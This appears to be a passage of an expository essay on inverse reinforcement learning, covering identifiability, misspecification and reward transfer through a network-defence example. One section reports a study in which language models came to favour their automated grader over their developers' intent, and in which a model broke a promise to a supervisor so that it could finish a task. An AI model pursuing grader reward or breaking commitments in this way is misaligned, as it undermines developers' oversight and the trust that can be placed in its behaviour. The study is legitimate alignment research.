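| A noisy expert's action frequencies (Boltzmann-rational or MCE) | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable transitions |
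| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rescaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and signs of the single-step rewards |

The first two rows assume that the observer knows the policy in every state, but a perfect expert may never enter some states. If a defender always stops the attacker before it reaches the operational server, the defender's log doesn't show how it would act after the server was compromised. The reward in those unvisited states can vary almost freely, as long as it doesn't make entering them attractive. A noisy expert eventually visits every state it can reach.

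A noisy expert's behaviour also determines the reward's ranking of all policies, not just the best one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and rescaling. The two designers agree on the best policy but rank some others differently. Starting from a clean machine with c = 0.5, a defender who restores at every step scores −8.10, slightly better than the −8.18 for one who never restores. With c = 1, always restoring scores −13.10, while never restoring still scores −8.18. This matters if training stops short of the optimum, because the two designers might then prefer different agents.

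### Why noise adds information to comparisons

A judge who makes errors is more informative than one who never does. For example, suppose two records both start with a compromised machine. In the first, the defender restores the machine and then waits on the clean one, for a total of −1 − c. In the second, it waits twice and the machine stays compromised, for a total of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. A judge who never errs prefers the first record if c is below 0.9 and the second if c is above it. This preference is enough to tell the two designers apart, but not to tell c = 0.5 from c = 0.6.

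Now suppose that the judge follows the softmax rule with λ = 1. Her log odds of choosing the first record equal the difference between the totals, 0.9 − c. She chooses it 60% of the time if c = 0.5 and 48% of the time if c = 1. An observer who sees her answer the same question often enough can estimate c as precisely as needed, because her error rate depends on the size of the difference between the totals. Noiseless comparisons would show only which total is larger.

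Noisy comparisons can reveal how much better one record is than another only if the judge's error rate depends on the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result needs exactly this kind of error, as well as unlimited data. A judge who picks the wrong record 10% of the time, however large the difference, gives no information about its size.

Not knowing how much better one outcome is than another can matter even when the goal is only to compute an optimal policy. Suppose one action always loses 1 point, and another loses either nothing or 10 points with equal probability. The first action is better because the second loses 5 points on average. If the larger loss were 1.5 points instead of 10, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the second action would be better because it would lose only 0.75 points on average. Noiseless comparisons can therefore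 be too ambiguous for planning when outcomes are uncertain, as they are in network defence. The other sources in the table are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

A designer who wants to know what an analyst cares about needs less ambiguous data than one who only wants to train an agent for the same network. Combining two data sources helps when each can distinguish rewards that the other can't, but Skalse and colleagues find that most sources share similar ambiguities within a single environment.

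### Preferences and irrationality

All these results require the right behavioural model. An analyst who leaves a compromised machine alone may consider a restore too disruptive, may have missed the alert, or may be helping the attacker. Each explanation combines a reward with an account of how the analyst acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring both from the data is impossible without further assumptions.

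Suppose we describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any reward, some planner fits, since a planner may ignore its input and always return π. No amount of data can rule out any of these pairs, because they all predict the behaviour perfectly. This ambiguity may remain even when the observer watches the same person in many environments, unlike the ambiguity left by a perfect or noisy expert.

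A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and identify three absurd pairs that are always among the simplest:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for all others
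- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

For the one-machine network, the first pair describes a defender that wants nothing and restores the machine out of habit when it is compromised. The second describes a defender that wants only to follow its rule. The third describes a defender that always chooses the action it dislikes most.

Any pair (p, R) that fits can be used to compute π by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code turn π into each of the three absurd pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the preferences also takes little code, because one can flip the sign of the reward and have the planner flip it back. A competent defender who wants clean machines and a perverse one who wants compromised machines therefore have descriptions of almost equal length. The argument assumes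 a programming language in which these operations are short, which holds for ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each human bias and its strength. They cite the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality as support. But the proof already shows that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward from its negative.

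The consequences are less drastic if the observer assumes something about the expert. For example, assuming that a trained analyst broadly wants to keep attackers out excludes the reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They infer that people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Nothing in the log can confirm such an assumption, so the designer has to justify it in some other way.

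### How wrong a behavioural model can be

In practice, researchers usually choose one of the standard models and accept that it is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate worked out how much error this can cause. Their measure of the distance between two rewards first removes any differences due to potential shaping, S'-redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites.

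For the two softmax models, they show that the recovered reward lies within a distance ε of the true one, whatever the true reward is, if and only if the expert behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of her own. An analyst who slightly overestimates the disruption of a restore but otherwise follows the softmax rule could meet this condition. A wrong temperature does no harm, because doubling both λ and v in Cao and colleagues' formula doubles every reward and leaves the ranking unchanged.

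A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9 but the true value is 0.89. Adding a shaping term with Φ(Clean) = 1,000 and Φ(Compromised) = 0 doesn't change behaviour at 0.9, so the observer can't rule it out. At 0.89, the term is no longer pure shaping and leaves an extra (0.9 − 0.89) × 1,000 = 10 points for every step that ends with a clean machine. A larger Φ makes the error larger. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee better than a distance of 0.5, which they consider very large. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities, which in network defence include the attacker's chance of success.

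Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to serious errors in the inferred reward. Two defenders with opposite rewards, both tiny compared with λ, will act almost at random, so their logs will look nearly the same. For this reason, no behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a small error for every possible reward.

Many experts are far from these worst cases. If the defender in the example restores compromised machines 89% of the time instead of 90%, the estimated advantage of restoring falls only from 2.20 to 2.09 points. Excluding extreme rewards, such as those with a potential of 1,000, would also limit the damage, as long as the true reward is still among the candidates.

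Another remedy is to model people's behaviour more accurately. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes work that adds detail to behavioural models by hand from work that learns the models from data. For example, researchers have added people's aversion to risk and their tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

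## When the environment or the attacker changes

The designers with c = 0.5 and c = 1 agree on the best defence only while p, the attacker's chance of compromising a clean machine, stays below about 0.89. The highest restore penalty that preserves the intended policy is 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9p), which falls as p rises and reaches 1 at about p = 0.89.

The effect is easier to see with penalties further apart, such as c = 0.1 and c = 1.2. At p = 0.5, the limit is 1.64, so both designers get the intended defence. When a faster attacker arrives, with p = 0.9, both designers retrain their agents on the old rewards. The limit is now 0.99, so only the agent with c = 0.1 still defends as intended. The agent with c = 1.2 leaves the machine compromised forever, because that loses 10 points in total, compared with 11.06 if it kept restoring.

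Whether this is a failure depends on the true penalty for a restore. If it is 1.2, giving up the machine is the correct response to an attacker who gets back in almost at once. If it is 0.1, and the designer used 1.2 only because it produced the right behaviour at p = 0.5, then her agent loses 10 points under the true penalty when it could have lost only 5.53. She can't tell from a perfect defender's log at p = 0.5 which case applies. A penalty between 0 and 0.9 would keep the intended policy optimal for every p, but to choose it for that reason she must already know that she wants the same policy against every attacker.

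Formally, changing the attacker changes the environment. In CAGE 2, replacing B-line with Meander changes the transition probabilities in many states at once, and attackers who adapt to the defence keep changing them. Changing the discount factor can also give different optimal policies to rewards that used to share one. For a general γ, the limit on c is γ/(1 − γ + γp). With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the limit is 0.67, so the rewards of the designers with c = 0.5 and c = 1 have different optimal policies even though the attacker is the same.

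### Rewards that depend on the outcome

S'-redistribution, which varies an action's reward by outcome but keeps the average, can do a lot of damage in a new environment. Suppose the designer with c = 0.1 changes the reward for waiting on a clean machine, adding 1 point if the machine stays clean and deducting 1 point if the attacker gets in. This looks like a sensible way to reward security, and at p = 0.5 it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

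At p = 0.9, waiting on a clean machine earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 on average. Restoring the machine has the same effect on the network as waiting but loses only 0.1, so the agent restores a clean machine at every step. It does this whenever p exceeds 0.55. If the designer had added and deducted 100 points instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.5005.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version in Theorem 4.2. The theorem allows any reward, any old and new transition probabilities, and any target number for each state and action. There is always another reward that has the same averages as the original in the old environment, and whose averages in the new environment equal the targets wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

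The one-machine network shows why. Let x be the reward for waiting when the machine stays clean and y the reward for waiting when the attacker gets in. To leave the average at zero for p = 0.5 and make it equal to any number L for p = 0.9, we need

0.5x + 0.5y = 0

0.1x + 0.9y = L.

The solution is x = −1.25L and y = 1.25L. Two different probability distributions give two independent equations, so a solution exists for every L. Choosing such values for both actions on a clean machine can make any of the network's four deterministic policies optimal at p = 0.9, including the policy of never restoring anything. At p = 0.5, all these rewards agree with the original.

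The result applies to every data source that leaves S'-redistribution undetermined, including the actions of perfect and noisy experts. Skalse and colleagues relate it to agents, such as robots, that learn in a simulator and then work in a real environment with slightly different dynamics. For network defence, it means that even unlimited recordings of an analyst in a cyber gym can't guarantee a usable reward for a live network where attacks succeed a little more often. This is a worst case, and a particular learning method might still return a harmless reward. Noisy comparisons of records avoid this problem, because a judge can compare an incident in which the machine stayed clean with one in which it was compromised, which reveals any reward attached to the outcome. But these comparisons can't reveal the reward for events that were impossible in the old network, such as a new attacker using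 a technique that nobody had simulated.

The theorem requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can't be redistributed across outcomes. A designer could restrict rewards in this way, but many natural security rewards depend on the outcome. For example, the designer wants to penalise server disruption, and the same defensive action may or may not lead to it.

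Even with the restriction, potential shaping causes a second problem. Shaping is safe for all transition probabilities if the added term uses the actual next state. But a reward that depends only on the state and action can contain only the average of that term, and that average is calculated for one particular attacker. The noisy defender described earlier takes the intended action 90% of the time at p = 0.5. One reward that fits this behavior makes both states equally valuable, and another makes a clean machine worth 10 points more than a compromised one. If we solve for the noisy (MCE) policy at p = 0.9, the defender with the first reward still restores a compromised machine 90% of the time, but the defender with the second does so only 54% of the time. The second reward for acting on a clean machine includes a deduction of 4.5 points for the average value of the next state at p = 0.5.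 At p = 0.9 the correct deduction would be 0.9, so each step on a clean machine scores 3.6 points too low.

### One defender against two attackers

An observer can tell which reward is the true one by watching this defender against both attackers and seeing whether its restore rate stays at 90% or falls to 54%.

Cao and colleagues turned this into a theorem for MCE experts. Each log gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function. If the same reward lies behind both logs, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

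λ log π₁(a|s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a|s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] + v₂(s).

With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for the 2n unknown values. The two logs can never determine a constant added to the reward, but they determine the rest of the reward if the environments differ enough.

Cao and colleagues' definition of "enough" is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test. Write the coefficients of the unknown values as a matrix, with one row for each state and action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, that is, if it has 2n − 1 linearly independent rows. For the one-machine network with γ = 0.9, where the sign of the last two columns doesn't affect the rank, the rows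 are:

| State and action | Clean, p = 0.5 | Compromised, p = 0.5 | Clean, p = 0.9 | Compromised, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, wait or restore | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.91 | −0.81 |
| Compromised, wait | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Compromised, restore | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

No row is a linear combination of the others, so the rank is 3, which is the required 2 × 2 − 1. If both attackers had p = 0.5, the top row would be a linear combination of the other two and the rank would drop to 2.

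Watching the defender under two discount factors can also be enough. When the transition probabilities stay the same, Rolland and colleagues' test requires only that the actions differ enough in where they lead, and the one-machine network meets that requirement. A designer can't easily change how much an analyst cares about the future, but she can end simulated incidents at random. For someone who would otherwise weigh all steps equally, a 10% chance that the incident ends after each step has the same effect as γ = 0.9.

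These methods require that the defender make mistakes in the way the MCE model predicts, with a known temperature, and that her reward be the same in both environments. An analyst at a bank and another at a hospital probably don't share a reward, but a single analyst who faces two scripted attackers in a cyber gym might have the same reward against both. The observer also needs to know each attacker's success rates.

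These assumptions can be partly checked against the logs. On a clean machine, waiting and restoring lead to the same next states, so a defender whose reward depends only on states and actions should restore clean machines equally often against both attackers. If the rates differ, no such reward fits both logs. They might differ because her reward also depends on outcomes, for example, or because she makes more mistakes when attacks come faster.

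Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is never identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the time of day, whose next value depends only on its previous value. A defender who gets 5 extra points for every step at night behaves exactly like one who doesn't, because no action changes when night comes. This does no harm as long as the agent can't control the variable. For this reason, Rolland and colleagues also study the weaker goal of finding a reward that fits two experts and is good enough to train an optimal agent for a third environment, even if it isn't the true reward.

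Assumptions about the form of the reward can reduce the number of experiments needed. If the designer is sure that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as compromised machines and restores, only the weights are unknown. In the one-machine network, a single noisy log determines both weights. But she may leave out something the analyst cares about.

Passing the rank test is also not enough when data are limited. Suppose the second attacker had p = 0.51 instead of 0.9. The matrix would still have rank 3, but the equation that fixes the difference in value between a clean and a compromised machine would have a coefficient of 0.9 × 0.01 instead of 0.9 × 0.4. Any error in the observed action frequencies would affect the answer 40 times as much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,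 give an example in which the conditions for perfectly known policies fail to guarantee transfer from finite data. They replace the yes-or-no rank test with principal angles, which measure how different the two sets of transition probabilities are. They guarantee that a reward recovered from two sufficiently different experts transfers to any transition probabilities, but with one expert they guarantee transfer only for small changes. A designer who can record her analyst against only one attacker would therefore have some assurance for a slightly faster version of that attacker, but none for a different kind of attack.

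Economists make this kind of transfer when they forecast the effects of a new policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that Gillingham and colleagues fitted to Danish car ownership. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that there was little data on lower taxes. The researchers inferred drivers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They concluded that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax could raise revenue, reduce pollution and benefit most citizens. Rawat and Rust stress that such work faces the same identification problem as IRL. Its forecasts therefore depend on the economists' assumptions about the form of preferences as well as on the data.

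### Experiments that the observer designs

Amin and Singh give the observer much more control. In their least restrictive setting, she can choose any transition probabilities and then see a perfect expert's action in every state. The reward depends only on the state.

Her procedure starts by pairing the states. In each state of a pair, one action stays there and the other moves to its partner, so the expert's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. A single environment can hold all the pairs. The winners are then paired in the next environment, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state remains. A similar tournament finds the worst. In each remaining state, the expert then chooses between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Each choice halves the range of α in which the expert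 could be indifferent, and the observer repeats this until the range is small enough. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of a thousandth of the reward's range, the procedure takes about 30 environments. It determines the reward up to scale and an additive constant.

A network analyst might have to choose between leaving one server compromised permanently and taking a gamble in which the attacker disrupts the operational server at every step from then on with probability α, and the network is clean otherwise. If she assigned these losses the same values as CAGE 2, 1 and 10 points respectively, she would be indifferent at α = 0.1. An experimenter could not arrange such choices for every state of a real network.

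Amin and Singh therefore also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy method picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining rewards, observes the expert, and repeats. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested it on mazes of 100 cells, where the observer could place walls but not move the agent at will. One cell was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When they used only one maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5 points. A cyber gym offers similar control, since a designer can swap attacker scripts, cut connections between subnets and change how often an exploit works. Researchers are still studying how to choose experiments, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active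 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

In practice, attackers decide which situations a defender faces. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also covers this case. A person has a fixed but unknown reward, to which each task adds a known reward. If the learner can choose the tasks instead, it can find the unknown part by binary search, raising the known reward for a state until the person's choice changes. The number of demonstrations then grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy, not with the number of states.

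If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward, because the same task could keep recurring, but it can still limit its mistakes. For each task, the learner proposes a policy, and a person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. Each correction rules out a substantial part of the remaining rewards, so there are at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) corrections, where d is the number of unknown weights, each between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.1 on the normalised scale, that is 48 corrections for two weights and about 1,065 for ten. The limit holds even if an adversary picks the tasks to cause as many mistakes as possible, which makes it unusually well suited to security. However, it requires an analyst who can recognise a poor defence and demonstrate the best one, and a learner who knows the transition probabilities for each new attacker, which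 are often unavailable during a real intrusion.

### An assumption in place of a second environment

Many designers will have expert recordings from one network and only ordinary activity logs from another. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They first resolve the ambiguity in the reward with an anchor, an assumption about the immediate reward in each state. For example, the designer might specify the reward for doing nothing. Only one reward function over states and actions is consistent with both the anchor and a noisy expert's policy.

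The usual procedure is to estimate the reward from the expert's network and then plan for the new network as if that estimate were correct, so any error in the estimate carries over. Hao and colleagues' contribution is to solve both stages together as one minimax problem, in which candidate value functions are checked against test functions chosen to expose violations of the value equations. This removes the leading effect of an imperfect fit in the first stage, but not the error from estimating the expert network's transition probabilities.

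They tested the joint method in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. With 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 ordinary ones from a changed version of the simulator, it reduced the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.74. The resulting treatment policy improved much less, with its shortfall from the best possible policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168. The gain in this test was therefore small for a designer who only wants a good defender. The method also needs expert data that cover the situations that matter in the new network.

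The anchor has to be right. Suppose the true restore penalty is 1.2, and the designer assumes that waiting is worth 0 in both states, although a compromised machine really loses 1 point per step. The only reward that fits the defender at p = 0.5 then gives 1.64 − 1.2 = 0.44 points for each restore of a compromised machine. The 1.64 is the benefit of the clean steps that follow a restore at p = 0.5, which this reward wrongly treats as an immediate bonus. At p = 0.9 the true benefit falls to 0.99, which is less than the restore penalty, so the agent should leave the compromised machine alone. But the reward for restoring it stays at 0.44, so an agent trained on this reward keeps doing so. More data or a better estimator would not reveal the mistake.

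### Motives that coincide in training

The same logic applies to two possible motives in language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues what its developers intend behaves identically to one that pursues whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader.

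The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If the model follows the grader, each copy should write in the style its own grader prefers. The researchers needed the conflict with users because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, and then following the grader would again look the same as serving users.

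To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for another model, Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, reports that this matches Redwood's view of how strongly each model had learned to cheat.

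They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's behavior favored the grader more strongly at later stages, while its behavior in conflicts between other authorities changed much less. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later stages absorb the documents better, and found that none accounted for the trend. They could not rule out every difference between the documents about the grader and those about other authorities.

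In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The second copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The first copy broke the promise in 40% of runs early in training and 87% late in training, while the second copy's rate fell from 24% to 9%. An observer who saw only the second copy late in training would have seen a model that nearly always kept its promise.

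## Rules for choosing one reward from the feasible set

Most training algorithms need a single reward function, but infinitely many fit any defender's log, so IRL methods add a rule to pick one. An example is the noisy defender who takes the intended action 90% of the time, again with p = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Cao and colleagues' formula gives every reward that fits this defender's log, and common rules pick rewards that differ even on whether a clean machine is better than a compromised one.

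### Wide margins and matched averages

Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy wins most clearly. Their linear programme maximises

Σ [Q(s, observed action) − highest Q(s, any other action)] − κ Σ |R(s)|.

Both sums run over the states. The observed policy must be optimal. Each reward must also lie within fixed limits, because doubling every reward would otherwise double the margins. The designer picks the weight κ, and a larger κ favours smaller rewards. For a perfect defender of the one-machine network, with rewards between −1 and 1 that depend only on the state, the programme assigns a reward of 1 to a clean machine and −1 to a compromised one if κ is below 0.62. If κ is above 0.62, it assigns 0 to both.

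The rule assumes that the expert's choices are decisive, which can push the reward to an extreme. Suppose the designer keeps the example's form, with −1 for a compromised step and −c for a restore. Waiting on a clean machine then beats restoring it by c, and restoring a compromised machine beats waiting by 0.62 − 0.38c. The sum of these margins grows with c, so for a small κ the solution is the highest permitted penalty, c = 1.64. For a larger κ the solution jumps to c = 0. Both values lie on the boundary of the permitted range, and training on either could produce a defence that nobody intended. Maximising the smallest margin instead of the sum gives c = 0.45, so even a small change to the rule matters. Another objection, which Rawat and Rust relay from Ziebart and colleagues, is that real experts make mistakes, so there may be no single reward under which their behaviour beats every alternative.

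A designer who only wants an agent as good as the expert does not need to choose one reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's value depends only on its expected discounted total of each feature. Under the intended policy, a machine that starts clean spends 3.10 discounted steps compromised and undergoes 3.10 discounted restores. An agent that matches both totals earns −3.10 − 3.10c, the same as the expert, whether c is 0.5 or 1.

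Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin falls below a tolerance ε. Some random mixture of the policies found then performs within ε of the expert, whatever the true weights are, provided their absolute values sum to at most 1. For two features and γ = 0.9, where total reward can reach 10 points, about 1,750 recorded incidents are enough to come within 1 point with 95% probability. They stress that the weights the algorithm finds need not be the expert's. If the true reward includes something the features leave out, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much is left out.

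The guarantee covers only averages. The 90% defender averages 3.31 compromised steps and 3.65 restores. An agent could match both numbers by choosing at random, at the start of each incident, to defend perfectly (86% of incidents), restore at every step (10%) or never restore (4%). Every reward built from these two features rates this agent the same as the 90% defender, which slips occasionally. An organisation would probably consider an agent that abandons one incident in 25 worse, which means that it cares about something the features omit.

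### Entropy and priors

Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to choose the most random policy among all those that match the expert's averages. The weights that make this policy optimal become the inferred reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022) justify the rule formally in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that the most random policy minimises the expected log loss, a standard penalty for bad probability forecasts, when an adversary may pick the true behaviour from everything consistent with the averages. The rule therefore limits the worst-case loss in predicting the expert, but it offers no similar protection to someone who trains an agent on the inferred reward and moves that agent to another network.

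The computation adjusts each weight until the model's average for that feature equals the expert's. For the 90% defender, with compromised steps and restores as the features, it gives weights of −4.88 per compromised step and −2.20 per restore. The penalty for a restore is therefore 0.45 times the penalty for a compromised step.

The result depends heavily on the list of features. If the designer lists only compromised steps, the most random matching policy still restores compromised machines 90% of the time, but it also wipes uncompromised machines half the time, because the method gives no weight to anything the designer left out. Using a separate feature for every state and action brings back the original ambiguity. The rule can't distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, so the answer depends on the starting weights.

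The kind of entropy matters too. The 2008 version used the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer warn that this favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. In the one-machine network at p = 0.5, uncertainty about whether the attacker will get in would add log 2, or about 0.69, to the objective at every clean step. Causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues adopted in 2010, includes only the randomness of the agent's own choices, so it removes this bonus.

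Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior, which gives each possible reward a probability before any data is seen. It then updates these probabilities according to how well each reward predicts the log. This has the advantage of measuring uncertainty. But two rewards that predict the log equally well keep their prior odds, however long the log is.

Suppose a designer can infer from a perfect defender's log only that c lies between 0 and 1.64, and considers all values in that range equally likely. The intended defence remains optimal against the faster attacker with p = 0.9 only if c is below 0.99, so the designer gives this a probability of 60%. Another designer fixes the restore penalty at 1, considers all penalties for a compromised step between 0.61 and 10 equally likely, and gets 96%. Both priors look neutral, and more data from the old network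 would not bring the two probabilities closer together.

Rawat and Rust note that Ramachandran and Amir also connected the maximum-margin rule to a prior. The rule gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, so a designer who uses it implicitly assumes that most rewards are zero. Computation also limits Bayesian IRL. When Gleave and Toyer wrote, researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, while entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots.

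### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor, such as a known reward for doing nothing in each state. Kang sets out the theorem, which Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. If the anchor action is waiting, Cao and colleagues' formula rearranges to

V(s) = r(s, wait) − λ log π(wait|s) + γE[V(s')],

where s' is the state that follows waiting. Everything on the right is known except V, and the equation has exactly one solution. The reward for every other action follows.

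Suppose the designer sets the reward for waiting to zero in both states. The defender leaves a compromised machine alone 10% of the time, and −log 0.1 is 2.30, so

V(Compromised) = 2.30 + 0.9 × V(Compromised) = 23.0

V(Clean) = 0.11 + 0.45 × V(Clean) + 0.45 × 23.0 = 19.0.

The rewards for restoring are then

Compromised: −0.1 + 23.0 − 0.9 × 19.0 = +5.8

Clean: −2.3 + 19.0 − 0.45 × (19.0 + 23.0) = −2.2.

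This reward reproduces the 90% defender exactly, but it makes a compromised machine worth more than a clean one. If neglecting a compromised machine carries no penalty, only a large bonus for restoring it can explain the defender's strong tendency to do so, and the defender can receive that bonus only after a successful attack.

Suppose the agent has a third action on a clean machine, blocking, which has the same immediate reward as waiting but always keeps the attacker out. An agent that blocks every attack always earns zero, while one that lets attackers in and restores the machine each time earns about 18 points in expectation. An agent trained to optimality on this reward would therefore not block.

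Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because, for any noisy policy, some reward with the chosen anchor fits it. For the same reason, no one can refute the anchor with logs from this network, so it has to come from outside knowledge. In the standard economic example, a bus company decides when to replace engines, and the invoice lists the price of an engine. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. The anchor there is to stop reading, which ends the story and has a reward of zero, whereas doing nothing about an intruder has no natural value of zero.

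### Small and simple rewards

Other rules select rewards that are simple by some measure. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study experts whose reward can change during a task. One of their rules picks the reward that changes the fewest times. Another puts the rewards for all time steps side by side in a matrix and minimises its rank, which is the number of features needed to represent the rewards. Minimising rank is hard, so in practice they minimise a convex substitute, the nuclear norm.

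The first rule was tested on a grid of 25 cells, with a reward that changed five times in 50 steps. It found all five changes when given the expert's exact policy. With 200,000 recorded trajectories it found an average of 1.1, and it needed eight million to find all five. When data are scarce, the rule therefore underestimates how often the expert's reward changes.

The researchers tested the second rule by moving the inferred reward to grids with new barriers or with cells that trap the agent, and measuring how well the resulting policy predicted an agent with the true reward. Higher scores are better, and on the grid with barriers the true reward scored −1.250, the low-rank reward −1.252 and an ordinary maximum-entropy reward −1.324. These are good results, but the researchers had built the true reward from just two features, the kind of structure the rule looks for.

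A least-squares rule needs no such structure. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* defines the least-squares reward as the one with the smallest average square among all those that fit, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it. For the 90% defender, the rule gives +0.3 for waiting on a clean machine and −1.9 for restoring it, and −2.0 for neglecting a compromised machine and +0.1 for restoring it. This reward mostly favors agreement with the log, because keeping rewards small limits how much value can differ between states.

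Adversarial IRL, which trains a reward model to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, often uses rewards that depend only on the state. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A controller from a method without this restriction failed completely, while an agent retrained on the state-only reward learned to crawl. Kang shows that the theory behind such transfer requires deterministic transitions, among other conditions, and transitions are not deterministic when an attacker succeeds half the time. An advantage of the restriction over the anchor is that it can be disproved from a log. No state-only reward fits the 90% defender, because waiting and restoring would have equal value on a clean machine.

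The following table compares four rewards that fit the 90% defender equally well. The first is the earlier reward with v = 0. The last column gives the gain from blocking one attack on a clean machine and then carrying on as before, which equals 0.45 × [V(Clean) − V(Compromised)].

| Rule | Clean, wait | Clean, restore | Compromised, wait | Compromised, restore | Gain from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
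| All values zero | −0.1 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Waiting anchored at zero | 0 | −2.2 | 0 | +5.8 | −1.80 |
| Least squares | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.0 | +0.1 | +0.06 |
| Maximum entropy, two features | 0 | −2.2 | −4.9 | −7.1 | +2.20 |

### Keeping the whole set

A designer can also keep every reward that fits and look for a policy that does well even under the worst of them. Suppose she knows only that c lies between 0 and 1.64. The faster attacker with p = 0.9 has just compromised the machine, and she must choose between the intended defence and abandoning the machine. The intended defence loses a total of 5.03 × (1 + c) points, which ranges from 5.03 to 13.25. Abandoning the machine always loses 10, so she abandons it if she wants to minimise the largest possible loss.

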